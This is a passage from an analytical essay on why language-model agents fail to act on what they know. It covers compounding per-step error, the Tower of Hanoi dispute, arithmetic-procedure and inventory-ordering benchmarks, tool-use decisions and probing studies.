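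GPT-5.5 and the BALROG models that overate despite advice in the prompt are counterexamples, because they had the cue and did not act on it. In one run, GPT-5.5's notes contained repeated instructions to load its saved chess program straight away, but the agent still spent its first steps listing and reading files. *LMAct* is harder to classify. Even with expert games in the prompt, a model still had to work out which earlier position resembled the current one, and the scores can't show whether it failed at that.

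A missing cue is also easy to confuse with poor perception. In NetHack's text map, "<" marks a staircase up and ">" marks one down. An agent that misreads the symbol or loses track of which level it is on will leave the dungeon, just like one that reads the map correctly but forgets the rule, and both could pass the quiz.

To separate them, researchers could save the game just before the fatal move and restart it many times from that point with different prompts. Some runs would continue unchanged, to measure how often the agent makes the mistake. In a separate call, researchers would ask the agent which level the character is on and where the staircase leads. In other runs, they would tell the agent to consider what it knows about stairs on its current level, without naming the level or stating the rule.

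If the agent answers the factual questions correctly, usually climbs the stairs without a reminder, and usually stays when given one, the likely cause is a missing cue. If it gets the level or the direction wrong, the problem is perception. If it answers correctly but climbs despite the reminder, the problem is how it turns knowledge into a choice.

The factual questions need a separate call because a question about the level could remind the agent of the rule. For the same reason, telling the agent that it is on level 1 beside a staircase up would be a poor test. If deaths fell, the statement might have corrected a misreading of the map or reminded the agent of the rule. The researchers would also need runs with an irrelevant reminder, such as one about wands, in case any interruption makes the agent more careful.

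A NetHack game from *Agent Plasticity* shows why this also matters for current models. The text screen showed an open door as "-", the same character as a stretch of wall, and GPT-5.6 Sol's route-finding program never treated the door as passable. The agent kicked the door, declared the level sealed, went back up and finished with 119 points. Claude Opus 5.5's program stalled in the same place, but the agent used the game's travel command to reach a square beyond the door.

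Sol may well know that NetHack draws open doors this way. If so, it didn't recall the fact when it was stuck, and a reminder about door symbols might have freed it. But the program that planned its routes also contained the misreading, so Sol would have had to stop trusting the program, or rewrite it, before the knowledge could change where it walked.

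## Carrying out a known algorithm over many steps

A NetHack agent can die because it misread the map or because it wasn't reminded of a rule. Researchers can rule out both causes by replacing the game with a prompt that contains a complete procedure and every number the model needs, then asking the model only to follow the steps. Models still make mistakes if the procedure is long enough.

### How small errors multiply

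If a model carries out each step correctly with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets through *n* steps without a mistake with probability *p*ⁿ. To find the length it completes half the time, set *p*ⁿ = 0.5 and take logarithms:

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln *p*

| Accuracy per step | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps |
| 99% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps |
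| 99.99% | about 6,931 steps |

When *p* is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can handle tasks ten times as long. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy has this effect, but it looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress seem to slow down while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing quickly.

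The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that a mistake at one step doesn't change the odds at the next, that the model never repairs a mistake, and that any mistake spoils the result. Real tasks break all of these assumptions. For example, a wrong value does no harm if no later step uses it. The formula also doesn't account for a model that stops before the end. It is still a useful baseline, because how a model's results differ from it can suggest what went wrong.

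### Up to 95 lines of arithmetic

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on written arithmetic procedures. Each procedure starts with two numbers, S1 and S2. Every step then adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier values and names the result, as in "S5 = S4 / S2". The model has to return the last value. The 55,000 procedures ran from 5 to 95 steps. On average, the models' first answer was right 63% of the time at 5 steps and 20% at 95.

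No single per-step accuracy fits both figures. A 63% success rate over 5 steps implies 91.2% accuracy per step, which would give about one success in 6,500 attempts over 95 steps. A 20% success rate over 95 steps implies 98.3% per step, which would give 92% over 5 steps. The models did far better on the long procedures than their results on the short ones predict.

They probably didn't improve as they went along. The averages combine very different cases, from Mistral 7B, which got 1.5% of all procedures right, to OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which got 60%. Suppose that a third of the cases fail at any length and that the model works at 98.7% per step in the rest. That mixture gives 63% at 5 steps and 20% at 95. (Any formula with two adjustable numbers can match two results, so this shows only that a mixture is enough to produce the pattern.)

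Some of the failures at short lengths have little to do with arithmetic. The prompt required models to show all their intermediate steps but also included the instruction "The output must contain only the tagged answer", meaning an answer between two markers. In one sample, Mistral 7B gave 12 as its answer, worked through every step correctly to reach 8, and then gave 12 again. For the same procedure, Olmo 3 7B answered 42, the number in the prompt's formatting example. The paper also shows Olmo working through that procedure correctly, so its 2% average is probably a poor measure of whether it can add and subtract.

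The steps aren't equally hard either. In procedures that only multiply, the median correct answer was about 6 × 10³¹. Panda and colleagues compared answers after rounding to three decimal places, so a model that got only the first ten digits right still failed. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. It also dropped by about 24 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps back instead of only the most recent one. Errors in some steps don't affect the final answer. In the procedure that Mistral and Olmo got wrong, for example, nothing uses the result of the fourth step.

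The researchers also looked at how the outputs went wrong. As procedures grew from 5 to 95 steps, the share of outputs with no readable answer rose by about 25 percentage points. Models increasingly wrote out fewer steps than the procedure contained, and some gave an answer before working through the steps. Accepting a correct answer anywhere in the output barely changed the average, so models rarely recovered from a wrong first answer.

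In an appendix, Panda and colleagues attribute the errors on long procedures mainly to incomplete execution rather than bad arithmetic. That explanation doesn't seem to fit Kimi-K2.5, the newest of the large models. Its accuracy fell by more than 55 points, while unreadable answers rose by 12 points and outputs with missing steps by 20. Even if no output had both faults, more than 20 points of the fall remain unexplained, probably because of wrong values. The step counts are approximate because software identified steps by searching the text for step labels.

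### What a mistake does to the next step

Sinha and colleagues designed a task with much more uniform steps. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn the researchers name a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. The model only has to execute the task, because it is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words).

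In a test of seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models from 2025, which were not allowed to write a rationale, all but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Under the formula, a half-way length of 15 means about 95.5% accuracy per step, which is well below the model's first-turn accuracy, so its accuracy must have fallen during the runs.

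Models were nearly perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two numbers. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers that the researchers gave them directly, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. The difficulty seems to come from keeping track of the state while doing something else.

As the turns go by, the conversation gets longer and contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these two effects, the researchers rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the model wasn't penalised again for an earlier error.

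Some of the decline came from length alone, since the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even with an error-free history. But accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but they also got worse when it contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of wrong sums with another wrong sum. The experiment shows the effect convincingly, but it doesn't test that explanation.

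Reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't have this problem, even when every previous answer was wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning had trained them to get the right result instead of continuing the pattern in the text, or because the setup deleted their earlier rationales, so each turn began without them. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Prompting Gemma 3 models to write a rationale did not remove the problem. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but this works here only because a running total doesn't depend on anything older.

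The researchers also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a rationale, no model managed more than six words. With one, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. GPT-5's result corresponds to an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. This estimate is rough because the frontier models had only 20 to 50 runs each and a model can correct its own errors while writing a rationale.

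### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about models and algorithms concerns a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

Before the largest of *n* disks can move, the other *n* − 1 have to be on the spare peg. The player moves them there, moves the largest disk, and then moves the *n* − 1 disks on top of it. If M(*n*) is the smallest number of moves for *n* disks, then M(*n*) = 2M(*n* − 1) + 1, starting from M(1) = 1. This gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ⁿ − 1. (Doubling 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 and adding 1 gives 2ⁿ − 1, so the pattern holds for every *n*.)

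*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested whether reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, could list every move needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon fell almost to zero. Even when the prompt included the solution algorithm, they failed at about the same size. Following an algorithm should take much less computation than finding one, so the researchers saw this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps.

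The collapse itself is less mysterious than it looks. Here is what the compounding formula predicts for a model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

This hypothetical model is as accurate on each move with ten disks as with five. Its success rate on the whole puzzle drops sharply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

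The models may have already known the algorithm but made mistakes while following it, which would also explain why supplying it didn't help. Sinha and colleagues interpret the result this way, noting that the models follow the correct plan for many moves before they fail. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on a less famous puzzle, Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers have to swap ends of a row. Supplying the algorithm made no meaningful difference there either, and the models collapsed much earlier, at sizes that need only about 24 moves. It is harder to attribute such early failures to a tiny error rate accumulating over a long task.

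Even for the Tower of Hanoi, assuming a constant error rate per move is too simple. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past 100 moves with 10 disks, but with 12 disks it made its first mistake before move 50. If every move had the same chance of error, the number of disks would not affect when the first mistake comes.

#### Output limits

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the models might have been running out of output tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a Tower of Hanoi solution for 12 or 13 disks fills a 64,000-token output. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer from getting too long. Claude Opus wrote most of this reply, and The Decoder reports that Lawsen later called it a joke filled with errors. Its arguments still circulate, so they are worth checking.

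Output limits mostly don't explain the failures on Tower of Hanoi. The 255 moves for eight disks take only about 2,550 tokens, and in a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move with eight disks usually comes at around move 40. They also dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks. Models may still have stopped early on the larger puzzles, since their rationales got shorter once the puzzles became too hard, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

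Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position the last one had reached. The model still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

This is good evidence that output limits are not the whole explanation. Splitting the task across requests doesn't remove compounding error, because the model still has to get all 255 moves right. It may also make the task harder in one respect, because a model that starts from a half-finished position has to work out where it is in the algorithm.

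*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure by Qwen3-4B, answering without extended reasoning, on a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The model's first moves were correct, but at move 23 it tried to put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. In the shortest solution, every odd-numbered move is made with the smallest disk, so a simple check would have caught the error. The model continued with invalid moves and wrote at move 63 that all the disks had arrived, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves.

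#### Unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen's other main objection, that Shojaee and colleagues at Apple counted models as failing puzzles that have no solution, is correct. One of their puzzles is a river crossing in which actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs. The researchers have since removed these cases, and reply that the models they tested already mostly failed with three pairs, where the solution takes only 11 crossings.

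When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, it reliably solved one with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. A simple routine solves this version: one pair takes another pair across, comes back alone, and repeats this until everyone is over, which takes 197 crossings. Since no actor ever leaves their own agent, the routine never breaks the rule. The model struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter problem with very few valid solutions.

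The number of steps alone is a poor guide to how hard a procedure is to follow. The ferry routine and the Tower of Hanoi solution both take about 200 moves, but the ferry routine repeats the same two crossings, while each Hanoi move depends on how far the player has got through a nested pattern.

#### Knowing the algorithm without being able to follow it

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. The solution takes 32,767 moves, too many for the models to write out, but he reports that they wrote the program with very high accuracy. He ran too few trials for reliable statistics, but the result is believable because the recursive algorithm is short and appears in many textbooks.

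Taken together with Apple's results, this comes close to a knowing-doing gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could state the algorithm precisely enough for a computer to run it, but couldn't carry it out by hand for ten disks. Lawrence Chan, an AI researcher quoted in The Decoder, asks why anyone should judge the model alone rather than the whole agent, including its tools. His objection is fair if the question is what a system can get done. But when a computer runs the program, the result can't show whether knowing the algorithm enables the model itself to follow it. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point with the example of a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration.

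### Do explaining and executing use separate pathways?

A model can also fail at a procedure so short that compounding error hardly matters. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether 9.9 is greater than 9.11, and it replied that 9.11 was larger. When asked how to compare decimals, it correctly explained that you line up the decimal points and compare digit by digit from the left. It used the same two numbers as a worked example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11. GPT-4o made the same mistake and also explained the method correctly.

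Sonnet noted that 90 is greater than 11, but then wrongly concluded that 9.11 was the larger number. Gemma 2 made the same kind of mistake with the untried buttons in the bandit test, where it also stated the relevant fact and then drew the opposite conclusion.

Zhang thinks that the cause is built into the way language models work. His argument has three parts:

- **Mixed meanings.** A model learns one starting representation for a piece of text from everywhere it appears. "9.11" can be a date, a software version or a number. When Zhang gave Llama 2 the words "9.11 is a", it continued with words such as "day" and "tragedy", but it continued "9.9 is a" with "number" and "decimal".
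- **Stored patterns.** The layers that would have to produce the result of a calculation can't do exact arithmetic, so training fills them with memorised patterns.
- **Separate pathways.** Training treats an explanation of a method and a worked calculation as two kinds of text to predict. Nothing makes the explanation guide the calculation, so the two develop along separate internal pathways.

The first two parts, if they are right, explain why models make arithmetic mistakes. Only the third explains why a model that describes a method correctly would fail to use it, and the evidence for that part is weak.

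Zhang's evidence that the pathways are separate relies on t-SNE, which projects a model's internal activations onto two dimensions. He acknowledges that it may miss relevant structure. t-SNE is good at keeping close neighbours together, but the distance between two clusters means little. Requests to explain and requests to calculate also use different words, so we should expect some difference in activations even if the model uses the same machinery for both. A better test would be to disrupt the activations a model uses to explain decimal comparison and check whether it still compares decimals equally well, as it should if the pathways are separate.

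The striking failures come from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, whose internals outside researchers can't inspect, but much of the evidence about what happens inside a model comes from Llama 2, a small model from 2023. Zhang expects reasoning models to face similar constraints but leaves testing that to future work.

His example counts against the strongest version of the claim, because when Sonnet explained the method, it also applied it correctly to the numbers it had got wrong. So it could do the comparison, and writing out the method seems to have helped. A simpler explanation is that the direct question prompted a quick answer, and the model didn't use the method because nothing led it to write the method out first.

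Zhang accepts that writing out intermediate steps helps, but regards it as a workaround, not a cure. Yet in Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four additions when it had to answer directly, while its reasoning counterpart R1 managed more than 100. It would be hard to account for such a large benefit from a model's own written steps if explanations could not guide execution.

### What is known about 2026 models

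Kimi-K2.5, a reasoning model from 2026, got 56% of Panda and colleagues' procedures right overall, slightly behind gpt-oss-120b from 2025, and its accuracy still fell steeply as the procedures got longer. Panda and colleagues didn't test any commercial frontier models. The most recent one in Sinha and colleagues' comparison is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the Tower of Hanoi dispute is about models from the first half of that year. It is therefore an open question how well the leading closed models of 2026 follow long procedures without tools.

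By the formula, a model that made Tower of Hanoi moves as reliably as GPT-5 added numbers would solve 10 disks about 90% of the time and 13 disks about 43% of the time. It would have to halve its error rate to solve 14 disks as often as 13. Even a much better model would still fail with only a few more disks, so we would learn very little from a headline about a new model failing at 14 or 15. It would be more useful to know the model's error rate per move and whether that rate rises after the first mistake.

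## From a correct reading of the situation to a wrong action

A model given a written procedure or a Tower of Hanoi puzzle starts with a complete description of the task. Most agents have to work out what is happening from partial evidence before they can decide, so a bad decision can come from misreading the situation or from reading it correctly and choosing badly. These errors need different fixes, because better information does little for an agent that already has the facts.

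A model can have the facts without knowing what to do, just as a manager can know that a port is blocked without knowing whether to order more stock or less. Several studies of this problem check only whether the model has the facts, so a wrong action may mean that the model never worked out what to do.

### Twenty-six weeks of stock orders

In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) had four models run the purchasing desk of an electronics importer for 26 simulated weeks. Each week, the agent reads a report, decides how much to order, and writes a short rationale. Sea freight costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 and takes one week, with a limit of 20 units. Each unit of unmet demand costs $20, and each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. An agent that spots trouble early can deal with it cheaply.

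Six hidden processes cause the trouble: customer demand, the main supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality, and Suez Canal closures. Each moves at random between normal and worse conditions, and the agent sees only symptoms. Longer waits at the port, for example, may come from congestion or ordinary variation. The supplier's scorecard is one grade too high, and a canal closure looks exactly like a false alarm for its first week.

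The agent's orders never affect these processes, so a random seed can fix all 26 weeks in advance and different policies can face the same sequence of events. Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two such policies. The simpler one ignores every symptom and orders enough each week to bring stock, including units in transit, up to a fixed target:

target = μ*L* + *z*σ√*L*

Here μ is the average weekly demand (20 units), σ is its usual variation (4), *L* is the number of weeks to cover (4), and *z* is a safety factor (1.67) based on the costs of running out and of holding stock. The target is about 93 units.

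The better policy, called the oracle, keeps a probability for every hidden condition and updates it by Bayes' rule when a report arrives. It then simulates about 200 possible futures, tries a short list of actions in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. It receives the same reports as the agent and never sees the hidden conditions. If it saw them, its lead over the agent would reflect both the agent's bad decisions and information the agent could not have had.

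An agent's skill score places its total cost between those of the two policies:

skill = (simple policy's cost − agent's cost) / (simple policy's cost − oracle's cost)

In one sequence, the simple policy spent $9,101, the oracle $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539. Compared with the simple policy, Claude Sonnet 5 saved $562 and the oracle saved $2,169, so Claude Sonnet 5's skill score was 562 / 2,169, or 0.26. An agent with a score below zero would have saved money by ignoring all the symptoms.

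To measure what the agents noticed, a separate language model read each rationale and listed the processes it described as a current problem. These are the results over 50 sequences, from runs completed in July 2026:

| Model | Problems named | Average delay | Skill | Cheaper than the simple policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
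| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models identified about the same share of problems, but two did worse on average than a policy that ignores symptoms. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at acting on what they see.

### What naming a problem leaves open

The table does not fully separate failures to read the situation from failures to act on that reading. The oracle has the true probabilities behind each process, such as the 85% chance that port congestion will last another week. The models got only a description in words, so part of their shortfall against the oracle may come from missing knowledge.

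The grading of the rationales is also coarse. "Demand" counts as correct whether sales are surging or in lasting decline, which call for opposite orders. False alarms don't lower the scores, so an agent that reported a problem in all six processes every week would name 100% of the problems with no delay. The two weakest models were the quickest to name problems, which may be because they detected problems better or just because they reported them more readily.

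Deb and Krishnan also report a "knowing-doing rate", which is how often an agent ran out of stock in a week when it had correctly named a problem. The rate is 24–34% overall and 34–43% in sequences where long port congestion overlaps with rising demand. But a shortage this week may come from an order placed three weeks ago, before there was anything to notice. Agents also ran out less often (11–19%) in the bad weeks they failed to diagnose, probably because the problems they missed were milder. Deb and Krishnan are right not to rank the models by this rate. It would be more informative if compared with the oracle's shortage rate in the same weeks.

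In week 16 of one sequence, Claude Sonnet 5 noticed severe congestion at the port and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had no stock left, but it ordered nothing, writing that the 104 units in transit were ample cover. Those units were delayed by the congestion it had noticed. It was out of stock for four weeks in a row, which cost $660 to $823 a week.

This is a serious mistake, but it isn't strictly a knowing-doing gap, because Claude Sonnet 5's action matched its rationale. The model didn't infer that goods behind a blocked port can't be counted on to arrive in time.

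DeepSeek-V4-Pro made the opposite mistake during a two-week canal closure. Within two weeks of correctly diagnosing the closure, the agent had locked in freight rates for four weeks, flown in extra units, and ordered 80 more when 117 were already on their way and demand was about 20 a week. It kept paying for these precautions after the canal reopened and finished with a skill of −1.45.

GPT-5.4 often named a problem without using the available remedy, which the paper counts as under-reacting. The model never paid for a batch inspection in 63% of the sequences with serious quality failures. Given the prices, skipping the inspection was probably often the right decision. An inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of the defective units, which make up 6% of a bad batch. Even if every rescued unit avoids $15 of rework and a missed sale worth $20, the saving is only $1.47 per unit delivered,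 so an inspection pays for itself only in batches of more than 27 units.

GPT-5.4 also rarely locked in its freight rate before or during a price spike. Locking fixes the current rate, so it helps only if the agent does it before the price peaks. Identifying a spike after it has begun isn't evidence that the agent knew to lock earlier.

### When the facts settle the answer

To show that a model fails to use facts it has, researchers need a task in which those facts alone determine the right action. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* includes 1,200 states that meet this condition. Apart from GPT-6.1, the paper mostly tests choice-only models, which receive a list of options and return a probability for each without writing text. These models are fast and cheap to run, but when they choose badly, they leave no rationale to inspect.

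Each state contains a record of past events and four rules in order, with the instruction to apply the first rule whose condition holds. The record establishes eight facts. Four of them matter to the rules, and the other four are distractions that each suggest a plausible but wrong action. JEV, a commercial choice-only model, did as follows:

| What JEV received with the rules | Right actions |
|---|---|
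| The record | 79% |
| The record and a list of the four relevant facts | 97% |
| The record and a list of the four irrelevant facts | 75% |
| A list of all eight facts, without the record | 100% |

JEV could read the relevant facts from the record almost perfectly when asked about them one by one, and it could apply the rules perfectly to a list of facts. But it often failed when it had to do both at once. Adding JEV's own earlier answers to the prompt raised its accuracy to 97%, so it had already been able to extract the facts it needed. This failure to combine facts is the first kind of failure the paper describes.

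Half of JEV's 251 errors came from applying a later rule when an earlier one also held. In another 103 cases, it acted on a fact that was true but had nothing to do with the rules. The paper calls this "capture by irrelevant cues". It was the main problem for Clef, a choice-only model from Cloudflare. Removing the distracting facts raised Clef's accuracy by 33 points, to 92%, and JEV's by about 8 points.

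GPT-6.1, which reasons before it answers, got 93% right from the record and 100% from the list of facts. It had read all four relevant facts correctly in only 26 of its 86 errors. Most of its errors here, where the facts provably settle the answer, therefore involved a misreading, whereas most of its wrong actions across the whole benchmark followed a correct reading. Adding its own answers to the prompt didn't help, because they contained the same mistakes.

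In a more realistic test, the researchers changed one field in a customer-service record so that company policy required a different action. JEV, Clef and two other models answered every factual question about the changed records correctly. But across 83 matched cases, they switched actions only 22% to 57% of the time, depending on the model.

### Choosing the next sub-goal

The third kind of failure appears in ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text. An agent might have to find an object, then clean, heat or cool it, and put it in a certain place. It doesn't know where things are at first, so it has to search cupboards and counters and remember which ones it has checked. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, the models choose from a list of all the actions available at each step.

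JEV picked a right action in 71.6% of 644 ALFWorld states. Adding a list of the facts a planner would need, such as where the agent had last seen each object, raised its accuracy by only 5.3 points. Telling JEV the next sub-goal, such as to search for an object or take it to an appliance, raised its accuracy by 16.3 points. With both the list and the sub-goal, its accuracy reached 93%.

The size of this gain is specific to JEV. Another choice-only model, Torchcast-27B, gained 27.5 points from the sub-goal, Clef gained about 6, and GPT-6.1, which was already right 95% of the time, gained 0.9.

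A sub-goal also leaves the model less to decide. Once the prompt includes the sub-goal of taking the plate to the sink, few of the listed actions still make sense. The gain is therefore good evidence that JEV's trouble was in choosing what to do next, but it doesn't show that JEV knew what to do and failed to do it.

In 41% of JEV's 183 errors, it had every fact right but named the wrong sub-goal, so it didn't know what to do next. In another 37%, it answered separate questions about the facts and the sub-goal correctly but still chose a wrong action. This second group, about a tenth of the 644 states, comes close to a knowing-doing gap in the strict sense.

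The sub-goal question has its own problems, however. GPT-6.1 gave the expected sub-goal in only 35% of states but chose a correct action in 95%. Either the model chooses actions without settling on a sub-goal of this kind, or the answer key leaves out some reasonable sub-goals.

The benchmark's answer key for actions is certainly too strict in places. The researchers used the simulators to calculate how good each choice was, and found that many of the actions marked wrong after GPT-6.1 had read the situation correctly were as good as the official answer. The share was 34% in ALFWorld, 64% in the grid world BabyAI, and 96% in TextWorld cooking games. The benchmark therefore overstates how often GPT-6.1 reads a situation correctly and then acts wrongly.

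### Knowing when to use a tool

An agent with tools also has to judge its own abilities, because it needs a calculator only for sums it can't do reliably. *From Knowing to Acting* tests this by asking a model which tools a task requires, without letting it start the task. In a separate run, the model does the task freely and the researchers record which tools it calls. Comparing its answer with its tool calls gives the four outcomes of a paired test.

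The paper's directional gap is the share of tasks with right knowledge and a wrong action minus the share with the reverse, so a positive value means that knowing is ahead of acting. On tasks that need tools throughout, qwen3-235b's gap almost disappeared when it reasoned first, but other models and kinds of task look quite different:

| Model | Tools needed throughout | Tools needed for part | No tools needed |
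|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-235b, instruct | +42.58 | −4.35 | −37.18 |
| qwen3-235b, reasoning | +1.96 | −9.16 | +6.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, instruct | +10.00 | −5.97 | +8.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | +3.87 | −13.92 | +33.67 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | +44.51 | +25.27 | +10.30 |
| GPT-5, reasoning | +15.81 | +72.55 | +35.67 |

Reasoning before acting doesn't close the gap in general. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it acts, has a slightly larger gap on tool-only tasks than the instruct version of qwen3-235b. On mixed tasks, GPT-5 named the right tools but failed to use the right set in 74% of cases. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that no tool was needed in 45% of the tool-free tasks, but called one anyway in nearly all of those. It still completed 96% of the tool-free tasks, so many of these calls were probably wasteful rather than harmful.

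It is also doubtful how much the instruct version of qwen3-235b knew. Its knowledge score was about 99% on tasks that need tools, but only 8% on tasks that need none. To score well on the first kind, it had to name the right tools, but it was bad at telling when a tool was necessary. A model that asks for tools almost every time will look knowledgeable on tasks that always need them.

These scores use the same answer key for every model, although a weak model may need a calculator where a strong one doesn't. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the need for a tool separately for each model. Each model answered every question ten times without tools, and if it failed even once, the researchers counted the tool as necessary for that model. They then offered the model a calculator for arithmetic or a search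 tool for factual questions and checked whether it called it.

Four small models (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B) made decisions that did not match their needs in 26.5–54.0% of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of 817 factual questions.

Those figures combine two different mistakes, calling a tool unnecessarily and failing to call one when it is needed. Most of Qwen3-8B's arithmetic mismatches were calls to the calculator for problems it could solve alone. It failed to call the calculator in only 24% of the problems where it needed one, while the other three models failed to do so in 70–75%. Some of the problems where a model was judged to need the calculator were borderline, since a model that got nine answers out of ten right still counted as needing help.

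### What a probe can and cannot prove

Cheng and colleagues used probes to test whether the models recognised that they needed a tool, because asking directly might prompt a model to assess itself in a way it wouldn't during the task. They trained one probe to predict from a model's activations whether the tool was necessary, and another to predict whether the model would call it. The necessity probe worked fairly well on arithmetic for most of the models but less well on factual questions.

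Cheng and colleagues traced each question and found that most mismatches arose between recognition and action. The probe usually showed correctly whether a tool was needed, but the model's behaviour didn't match. They call this a knowing-doing gap.

But a successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations. The activations for an arithmetic problem must represent the numbers in it, and long multiplications are harder than short additions. A probe could therefore learn to predict failure from the size of the numbers, even if the model never computed whether it needed help.

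The method also makes the paper's result more likely. The researchers trained the necessity probe to match the actual need for a tool, so its readings will tend to agree with that need more often than the model's behaviour does. Most mismatches will then be between the probe's reading and the model's action, as the paper reports.

Cheng and colleagues also report that, in the late layers at the last token before the model responds, the two probes read nearly perpendicular directions in the activations. This would fit a model in which recognising the need for a tool has little influence on whether it calls one. However, two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. The models also often called tools they didn't need and failed to call tools they needed, so the two probes had quite different things to predict, and the angle between them may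 only reflect that mismatch in behaviour.

### Watching a decision form

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's action changes. Okcu and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, in a maze of 9 × 9 cells. The agent has to pick up a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it sees the whole maze and chooses one of four directions.

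To measure what the model believed, researchers asked it questions in separate calls, such as whether the cell to its left was a wall. They also trained probes to read the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open.

To estimate what the model wanted, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which starts from observed choices and works out what values would explain them. Every state *s* gets a score *g*(*s*), and the probability of a move depends on the score of the state it leads to:

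P(move) = exp(*g*(next state)) / sum of exp(*g*) over the states that the four moves lead to

The researchers adjusted the scores to make the model's actual moves as likely as possible. If the agent usually steps towards the key, for example, states nearer the key get higher scores.

The belief-action gap is the expected score of the best available move minus the expected score of the move the model made. Both are averages over the agent's possible states, weighted by the probes' probabilities. The gap fell from 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.27 when it reasoned first. The probes became less accurate over the same interval; for example, the rate at which they identified the agent's exact position fell from 35% to 13%. A more accurate representation of the maze therefore doesn't seem to explain the smaller gap, although the relevant information may have been in activations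 that the probes didn't read.

This gap measures whether a move fits the model's own inferred preferences, which may be bad. An agent that consistently walked away from the key could have a gap near zero. The inferred scores were also poor at predicting moves in new states, with 29% correct before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some of the measured gap may therefore come from errors in the inferred preferences.

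#### The moment of commitment

The researchers cut off the model's reasoning at up to 80 points in each decision and forced it to choose a move. They define the moment of commitment as the point after which the model's preferred move never changed. In the median case, this came about halfway through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. When the model also stated a final choice in its reasoning, the commitment nearly always came first, by a median of 523 tokens.

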